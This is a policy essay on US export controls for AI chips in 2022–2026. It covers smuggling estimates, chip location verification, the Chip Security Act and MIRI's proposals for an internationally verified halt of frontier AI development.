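| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | BIS drops a test that Nvidia had got around by slowing the connections between chips, and extends the controls to Chinese companies' operations worldwide |
| December 2024 | BIS lists 140 more entities and covers more foreign-made goods |
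| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and the rule on chip factories |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
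| November 2026 | BIS restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at roughly 36,000, do not. An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. None of the conditions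 concerns how safely the buyer develops AI.

Amodei said in January that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Washington had recently relaxed its ban on selling H200 chips to China, but China bought few of them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, and that Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling as many H200 products as its licences allowed.

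Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS closed this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between sites. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies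 operating there.

Foreign customers can also use chips that stay in the United States, which is a separate problem because those chips are never exported. In June 2026 Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed a bill that would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers were using their data centres to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

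The bills attached to the defence bill go further, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. McGuire says the act would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track chips after shipping them.

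Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a similar measure in 2025. This time Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, gave it on 3 December, shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling. McGuire expects all three bills to pass by the end of the year, but none had become law by 5 December.

### What the controls have achieved so far

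The controls have probably affected China's computing power more than the quality of its best models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters the group could identify, and China about 15%. These figures are based on where the machines are, so China's share leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips are easy to miss.

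Chinese factories can't yet make up the difference. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre vendor Introl, estimated that China could legally buy at most 900,000 H200-equivalents under the January rule, twice what its own factories could produce in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 450,000. If China had bought its full allowance, its supply of new chips for the year would have tripled. The estimate is rough, but even a large error would leave American supply well ahead, because the allowance is only half the number of H200s shipped to American customers.

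The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much narrower. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months if American companies paused frontier development, which also suggests a short lead.

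A large advantage in chips can produce only a small lead in time. Suppose that better chips, larger clusters and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power behind frontier models by ten each year. A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power is then log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 years behind, or about eight months. The leader would have to limit that country to a hundredth of its own computing power to stay two years ahead. If progress were faster, at a hundredfold a year, a fivefold advantage would give a lead of only about four months. But if AI systems were doing most of the research, the side with more chips would also improve faster, and its lead could grow.

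The narrow gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because without them it might have been narrower, or China might have been ahead. The controls also haven't had a very fair test, since Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until last month. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. If the gap doesn't widen, that will be stronger evidence against the controls than any so far.

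### How much of the catching up is copying

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model can learn to do much of what the other does without its developer repeating the expensive original research. The technique is common in the industry, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

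People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November that one American official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and none gave a measurement. The official also had a reason to blame copying, since the other obvious explanations are skilled Chinese researchers and gaps in the export controls.

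The usefulness of chip controls depends on whether Chinese companies have caught up mainly by copying American models or through their own research. If they mostly copy, they can stay close behind with few chips, and a chip ban won't give the US much of a lead unless American companies also protect their models' outputs. But a company that depends on copying would struggle to go beyond the model it copies. If American companies paused, it might catch up within months and then slow down sharply, which makes a unilateral pause less risky than Scher and colleagues' six-month figure implies. If Chinese companies have instead relied mainly on their own research, they could overtake a paused America, and chip controls matter more.

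### Five arguments for the same controls

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that denying China chips and chipmaking machines would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. In September he argued that his proposals would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). This plan works only if chips are a large part of what holds China back, the leading companies slow down once they are safely ahead, and the time they gain is enough. Pessimists mostly reject the third condition, since they don't think a few years of careful work would align superintelligence. Moderates should worry about the second, because a lead over Moonshot won't help Anthropic slow down if it is afraid of OpenAI.

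Amodei supports chip export controls partly for safety reasons, but in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weights models he called misuse and alignment problems his "secondary concern". By September he was warning that a Chinese lead would itself be a grave danger.

Pessimists are more interested in slowing overall development. Scher and colleagues make the general case for buying time, though they would do it by treaty. The argument assumes that the extra time is worth more than the benefits it delays, which pessimists accept and moderates accept only for some kinds of delay. It also assumes that chips withheld from China won't go to someone else, though at the moment they probably do. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that factories and memory suppliers have struggled to keep up with demand for AI chips, so Nvidia can sell to an American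 company whatever it can't sell to a Chinese one. A ban on chip sales may therefore speed up frontier development slightly, by moving computing power from the followers to the leaders. Controls on chipmaking machines are better suited to slowing development because they reduce the number of chips in the world, although ASML might find other buyers for some of its machines.

An international agreement on AI would be easier to reach if fewer countries were developing advanced systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should keep advanced chips away from rogue actors, much as they restrict the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Their main concern was terrorism and similar misuse, but the same restrictions would also reduce the number of countries that needed to sign a treaty. Both pessimists and moderates can accept this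 argument as long as the excluded countries don't start making their own chips. It supports controls on sales to third countries better than controls on sales to China, because any serious agreement would have to include China.

MIRI's plans for an off switch suggest another reason for export controls, which is to keep chips where governments could enforce a later agreement. Governments can inspect or shut down a known data centre in an allied country much more easily than a secret one in China. This matters more to a pessimist, but a moderate who wants to preserve the option of a halt can accept the reasoning too. The same reasoning may count against restricting cloud access, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on a provider that can cut it off. If the November rule drives that company to use Huawei chips in China, the rule will have put its computing power beyond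 those governments' control. Someone who cared only about enforcing a later agreement might have preferred to let Chinese companies keep renting, on condition that the provider reported large training runs.

The fifth argument is that controls give the United States something to trade. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies block its adversaries' access to chips and then offer them a share of AI's benefits if they gave up competing. The offer works only if China wants what the United States is withholding, the United States is willing to supply it, and the United States can stop supplying it if China cheats. China's limits on H200 purchases cast some doubt on the first condition. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the second harder to meet, since a president couldn't offer Blackwell chips during the ban without going back to Congress. Trump allowed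 H200 sales to China after meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025, but the publicly announced price was a quarter of the proceeds, which does nothing for safety.

| Aim | Premise most in doubt | Pessimists | Moderates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a lead and spend it on safety | The leaders will slow down, and the time will be enough | Mostly reject | Often accept |
| Slow the total pace | Chips withheld from China won't speed up someone else | Want it to be true | Divided over whether to want it |
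| Leave fewer actors to coordinate | Excluded countries won't build their own supply | Accept for now | Accept for now |
| Keep chips within reach | Controls won't drive China to chips nobody can inspect | Need it most | Accept as insurance |
| Hold something to trade | Beijing wants the chips and Washington would part with them | Accept if the price is a halt | Accept for smaller concessions |

Several of these aims conflict. A leader that wants to keep racing will use every chip it can get to develop more advanced AI, which defeats the aim of slowing down. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A pessimist can support the same rule but would disagree with him about what American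 companies should do next.

Trading chips also conflicts with keeping a lead, since each chip sold to China reduces it, and with keeping chips within reach, unless inspectors can track them. Limiting the number of developers fits well with keeping chips within reach, because both favour a few large, known data centres. But both also concentrate power in whoever controls those data centres, which is one of the dangers that worries Greenblatt and Ngo.

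### Whether the controls backfire

Huang argues that export controls help China's chip industry. He says that if American suppliers leave, Huawei gets a protected market in which to grow and set standards, and he compares this to American mistakes over 5G mobile networks. He has a large financial interest in the Chinese AI market, which he valued at $50 billion in 2025. Chinese analysts cited by Tao think demand for affordable AI services, rather than the controls, could speed up the move to domestic chips. They think tighter controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power.

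Supporters answer that losing its best suppliers rarely makes a country more capable in the short run. Beijing also restricted H200 imports in 2026 just when Washington allowed them, which suggests that it would have built up its own industry anyway. Controls on chipmaking machines slow the growth of the factories that controls on chips might encourage, which is a good reason to have both.

That answer seems right over a few years but much weaker over decades, because a determined country can eventually learn to make its own machines. The objection should therefore trouble pessimists more than Amodei, who wants a lead for the next three to five years, the period he thinks matters most. A halt might last decades, and a few governments would need to keep control of the supply chain until the end. Chip controls might help bring about a halt, but if they also lead China to build an industry that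 needs nothing from ASML or TSMC, the halt would be much harder to maintain.

Another objection is that the controls damage relations with China, whose cooperation a treaty needs. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Global Times, called Amodei's proposals "hostile" and thought it contradictory to call for cooperation with China while trying to hold it back. Global Times is a state newspaper and would be expected to object to American controls, but a Chinese negotiator who believed that the controls were meant to secure permanent American dominance would have little reason to trust an American offer of a joint halt.

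Rival governments can still negotiate while export controls are in place. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the United States and the Soviet Union still signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in September 2026 while the dispute over chips continued. Controls could still affect what each side will concede, and the United States might reduce the damage by saying publicly what would make it lift them. Neither the November rule nor the AI OVERWATCH Act offers China anything in return for better safety practices.

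The controls also do nothing about competition among American companies, which is the source of most of the pressure on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all buy Blackwell chips. This limits what the controls can achieve but is not much of a reason to oppose them, except that chips diverted from Chinese buyers may let the American companies race faster. A moderate who counts on a lead needs something else to make the leading companies use that lead, such as the mandatory testing Amodei has called for or the slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September.

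### An offer to relax the controls in return for inspections

Suppose China offers to let foreign inspectors into its large data centres to count chips and check what developers are training. In return, the United States would license the export of 100,000 H200s a year to China. By Introl's figures, that would add about 22% to China's domestic supply of 450,000. If China's total computing power rose by the same proportion, and effective computing power at the frontier grew tenfold a year, China would gain about one month on the United States.

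An American official who wanted a lead over China to allow time for safety work might well accept losing a month of it in exchange for inspections. If inspectors could confirm that no Chinese company was about to overtake, American companies could safely slow down for longer. An official who wanted the lead in order to win a race would refuse, because the inspections wouldn't help with that.

Someone who wants to slow AI development overall would ask what the inspectors could enforce, because counting chips doesn't slow anything by itself. If Nvidia diverted the 100,000 chips from American companies, frontier development might slow a little while China sped up. If the deal also limited the size of training runs in both countries, it would be well worth the chips.

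People who want fewer developers to coordinate would want the new chips to go to two or three inspected companies rather than twenty. Supporters of the off switch would probably be the keenest on the deal, because the United States would give up control of 100,000 chips a year to learn about 450,000 that it otherwise couldn't see. People who have always regarded the controls as something to trade have been waiting for a deal like this, and their only question is what the United States should get in return.

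The answers change if the inspectors can visit only the data centres that receive the American chips.

| Reason for backing controls | Inspectors see every large data centre | Inspectors see only the imported chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead to spend on safety | Accept | Refuse |
| Lead to win a race | Refuse | Refuse |
| Slower total pace | Accept with limits on training | Refuse |
| Fewer developers | Accept if few companies get the chips | Little gained either way |
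| Chips within reach | Accept | Refuse, because most Chinese chips stay hidden |
| Something to trade | Accept | Hold out for more |

Pessimists and moderates could both accept the broader deal, though a pessimist would treat it as a first step towards a halt and a moderate might be content with the deal alone. Both would want Nvidia to deliver the chips in batches, each after a round of successful inspections, because Washington can't recall chips that have already been delivered.

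American law would probably allow the deal. BIS already reviews H200 licences case by case, although the AI OVERWATCH Act could give Congress 30 days to block them. The harder problem is that Beijing has been refusing H200s. It might ask instead for Blackwell chips or ASML's machines. Selling Blackwells would reduce the US lead more than selling H200s, and the Act would forbid it for at least 18 months. ASML's machines would be the worst thing to sell for anyone who wants a long halt, because Chinese factories could still be using them to make chips years after the inspections had ended.

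## Tracking where AI chips are

An export licence covers a chip's first destination, but American officials have no reliable way to check that the chip stays there. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive conceded to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China. Location verification would help officials enforce export controls. It could also give governments a register of chips to use if they ever agreed to halt frontier development.

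### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Many were more powerful than the H100, so together they equal about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

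Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts from cases described by prosecutors and journalists, which involve about 157,000 chips. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was passing them on to China. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven, so Epoch AI gave them less weight. It then scaled up the total, assuming that outsiders had detected about a quarter of all diversion, a rate it chose partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud.

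For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who avoid middlemen. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

The method for counting sellers came from CNAS, a Washington think tank, which found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The newsletter ChinaTalk also based its estimate on CNAS's figures. The three estimates are fairly close, but this is partly because they share assumptions.

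Trade statistics are more independent evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers who hid the destination from Malaysian officials would create such a gap, though countries often record the same trade differently.

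### How a chip can prove its location

The most promising method times a chip's reply. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a digitally signed challenge containing a random number. The chip checks the signature, signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server confirms which chip replied and records how long the round trip took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is unpredictable.

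No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it has covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the island of Hainan, in China's far south. A chip that replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore couldn't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

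Real signals take longer than this. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables follow indirect routes, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius. A chip 300 km away could in theory reply in 2 milliseconds, but if delays increase that to 14, the server can only establish that the chip is within 2,100 km. For a server in Singapore, that radius includes Hainan. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest time removes much of the delay from queues.

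Using several servers also helps narrow down a chip's location. Suppose two servers stand 2,400 km apart and each gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. Each reply places the chip within a circle 3,000 km across. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area 600 km wide and 1,800 km long, and a third server could shrink it further. A worldwide network would need between 39 and 500 servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which draws on a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

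The method works worst near China's borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam only if the chip replied in under a millisecond. R Street points out that smugglers could deliberately keep chips in places where the estimates are ambiguous.

### What tampering could do

Smugglers gain nothing by delaying the reply, because that only makes the chip look farther away. Forwarding the challenge through a relay in Malaysia to a chip in China doesn't help either, because the message still has to travel to China and back. To fake the chip's location, they would have to copy its secret key and let a computer in Malaysia reply with it, or take control of a server and make it report false times.

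How hard the key is to copy depends on which part of the chip does the signing. CSET found that signing in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but manufacturers can't add it to chips they have already sold. CSET recommended using firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, as a compromise. Some controlled chips lack the protected area that this scheme relies on.

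Disconnecting the chip is much easier. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. Suppose a manufacturer tracks a million chips abroad, smugglers take and disconnect 5% of them, and 5% of the rest stop replying for legitimate reasons. Officials would then have 50,000 smuggled chips and 47,500 legitimate ones to investigate, and couldn't tell which were which just from the missing replies. But large smugglers move chips in bulk, so if thousands of one customer's chips stopped replying in the same week, officials would know where to send an inspector.

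### How tracking compares with inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria.

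The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. However, a simulation can't show how quickly real smugglers would learn to defeat the pings. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by the think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, compared with the $2.5 billion of chips in the Supermicro case.

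CSET was more cautious about what tracking would achieve. Tracking would give officials leads and force smugglers to spend money evading it, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. He also said that pings have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up a lead.

Even imperfect leads would improve on what BIS relies on now, which is trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and some checks abroad. American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can show where a shipment goes, but officials have to suspect it beforehand.

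A government could instead ask companies to attest that their chips are where they should be. That costs almost nothing and might make a careless company check its stock, but a front company set up for smuggling would lie.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to use some mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Inspections, company attestations and pings would all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the law could be strict or nearly useless. Shao (2026) criticised the bill in a law journal for its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms.

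The March version also gave Commerce more time, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
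| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Commerce could act sooner than any of these dates. Rehman, who campaigns for a treaty to pause AI, thinks some of them may come too late to matter. More secure chips in 2030 would be of little use to someone who, like Jurkovic, expects superintelligence in early 2028.

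In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congressional leaders have since agreed to include all three, but the final text may differ from the March version.

### Whether tracking is feasible

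The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says that in private technical discussions the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview also reports that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

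Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia evidently thinks tracking is possible too. On 1 December it announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. BIS will be able to audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

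The association may still be partly right. It represents many companies, and a scheme that works on Nvidia's recent chips may not work on older chips or competitors' chips. Fleet Intelligence also hasn't been shown to withstand a determined smuggler. CSET rejected inventory software in general because it wasn't secure enough, and Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether its tool could prevent smuggling.

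### Enforcement now and a register for later

Moderates who want democracies to keep a lead support tracking because export controls do little if smugglers can get around them. The time it would gain them is less clear. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power, and effective computing power at the frontier grows tenfold a year, then stopping all the smuggling would have set China back by about two months. Tracking would stop only some of it, but a delay of up to two months may still be worth having, since a software-only scheme is cheap.

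For someone who wants a halt, a list of chips matters more than briefly delaying China. Governments would need the list before a halt began, because afterwards anyone who wanted to keep training models would have a reason to hide their chips. Together, the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved by the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in under five days. A tenth of them could do it in about six weeks.

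The March version of the act would let Commerce record the location and user of every advanced chip that American companies export. Rehman wants to make these records compulsory because they would help governments catch smugglers now and verify a treaty later. A moderate who wants to keep the option of a halt could also support the requirement.

But the records would cover only part of what a halt requires. They would leave out chips that American companies install in the United States, where most of the world's large AI clusters are, as well as chips made in China and those that smugglers have already delivered. The gap for smuggled chips would shrink as owners replaced old hardware, but registering chips in the United States would require another law.

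### Privacy, security holes, lost sales and announced inspections

The country a chip is in reveals little about how its owner uses it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March version seems to go further by requiring companies to report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to fix faults, but this is still far from surveillance. Leaving the data with companies should worry pessimists more than privacy advocates, because governments would need it to enforce a halt.

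Security is a more serious problem. R Street argues that sending location checks through a chip's protected area, which is meant to keep data safe, would give attackers a new way into it. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or manipulate delays. Any new code can have bugs, and firmware that runs on millions of chips should get outside testing before anyone relies on it. But a location check only has to sign a random number, and it doesn't need access to the customer's data or the ability to stop the chip. If attackers disabled the servers, officials would lose track of some chips, but the chips would keep working.

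That would change if chips needed permission to run. Foster plans to propose licences for operating advanced chips, with a check before a chip can connect. An attack on such a system, or government abuse of it, could shut down data centres. Pessimists might welcome the power to shut them down as part of an off switch, but a moderate who shares Ngo's fear of government tyranny could reasonably support tracking and oppose the licences.

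Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Beijing summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged security risks, including American plans for tracking. The likely losses are small for now, because Nvidia sells few chips legally to China and demand elsewhere exceeds supply. CNAS (2026) argues that the shortage makes tracking more urgent, because each smuggled chip is one fewer for American and allied companies to buy. If supply caught up with demand, a competitor such as Huawei could win customers by offering chips that the US government can't track.

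Advance notice can defeat an inspection. In 2025 testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information into smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other servers. The March version of the act allows "periodic" audits, which Commerce could interpret as scheduled visits. Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections, as in nuclear arms control. Inspectors could also send each chip a signed challenge, since a copied label doesn't contain the secret key.

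Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who was using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. BIS's November rule on remote access covers some of these customers, but a government enforcing a halt would also have to find out what the chips were computing.

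## Building the capacity to halt frontier AI development

With a register of chips, governments would know where most of the world's AI computing power is. To stop frontier development, they would also need legal authority over the chips and a way to check what each data centre is computing, and rival countries would have to trust the results. MIRI wants governments to start building this capacity now, even if they never use it.

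### What an off switch includes

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. The authority might be the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. A halt is the moratorium itself, which would last until researchers had good reason to think they could safely resume. Barnett and Scher want a halt, but they recognise that most governments don't, so they mainly ask that humanity keep the option open.

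Shutting down one model is a much smaller task than halting frontier development. Under a law such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, officials might order a company to shut down a model, but other companies could keep training more capable ones. Barnett and Scher count this kind of emergency response as part of an off switch but consider it insufficient. They would want it followed by a pause of months or years, and then a longer moratorium. None of this can be done with a single physical switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that capable systems run across many computers, so even a company's own emergency controls have to work in layers.

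The agenda compares four ways the coming years might go. In the one Barnett and Scher favour, countries build an off switch and eventually use it. In another, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI everywhere. In a "light-touch" world, private companies continue to develop AI under little regulation, roughly as now. In the last, great powers keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher judge the risk of losing control of AI to be low with an off switch and halt, medium under threats of sabotage, and high in the other two. But they judge the risk of locking in a bad regime to be medium with an off switch and halt, the same as in the light-touch world.

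### Four premises

The argument for building an off switch early has four premises:

1. A halt may become necessary.
2. The capacity to halt takes years to build.
3. Governments could not improvise it in a crisis.
4. Having the capacity does not commit anyone to use it.

Most people who take catastrophic risk seriously can accept that a halt may become necessary. In the earlier worked example, preparing for one was worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of alignment failure above about 4%, as long as there were no false alarms. Someone who shares LeCun's view of AI doom would reject the premise, as would someone who thinks any government strong enough to enforce a halt would be more dangerous than AI.

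How long the capacity takes to build depends on the kind of halt. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Officials could then cut the power. It would take much longer to build a system that lets chips keep running for permitted purposes and convinces a rival country that nobody is cheating. Negotiations can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced their nuclear arsenals.

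A government could therefore probably improvise a crude domestic halt, but not a lasting international one. Barnett and Scher treat part of this as unsettled, since their agenda's roughly 400 research questions include which components need long preparation and whether an American president could legally halt development tomorrow. The best reason to prepare is that a domestic halt might leave little time to arrange an international one. If a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, American diplomats would have that long to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections.

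Governments could use parts of an off switch for other purposes, even though building one does not oblige them to halt anything. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that much of the work would also help a US national project, which they call reckless. A president with a complete register of chips and legal authority over data centres might requisition those centres for an AI race.

Barnett and Scher concede that people disagree about whether the world needs a halt, but they think the case for being able to carry one out "should be uncontroversial". Few people would object to that in the abstract, but someone has to decide on humanity's behalf, and in MIRI's draft agreement that would initially be the governments of the United States and China. Barnett and Scher's claim is a good argument for research and planning but a much weaker one for any particular mechanism, because each has its own drawbacks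 and opponents.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed design for a halt. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A technical body under it would run the inspections and update the limits.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. The country would then send the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

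Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would need approval to move chips. The council could also limit how many chips the world produced each year, so that no country could stockpile them, leave the agreement and race ahead.

Finding out what chips are doing is harder than counting them. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a prohibited computation leaves no physical trace, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. The draft relies partly on the difference between training a new model and inference, which means running a finished one. With 2025 methods, chips training a model must exchange far more data with each other than chips doing inference. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which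 would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical.

Inspectors could also have operators declare each job, then rerun a sample to check that the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network connections and records the traffic for inspectors to check later. The device would not cover undeclared clusters. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify.

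| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
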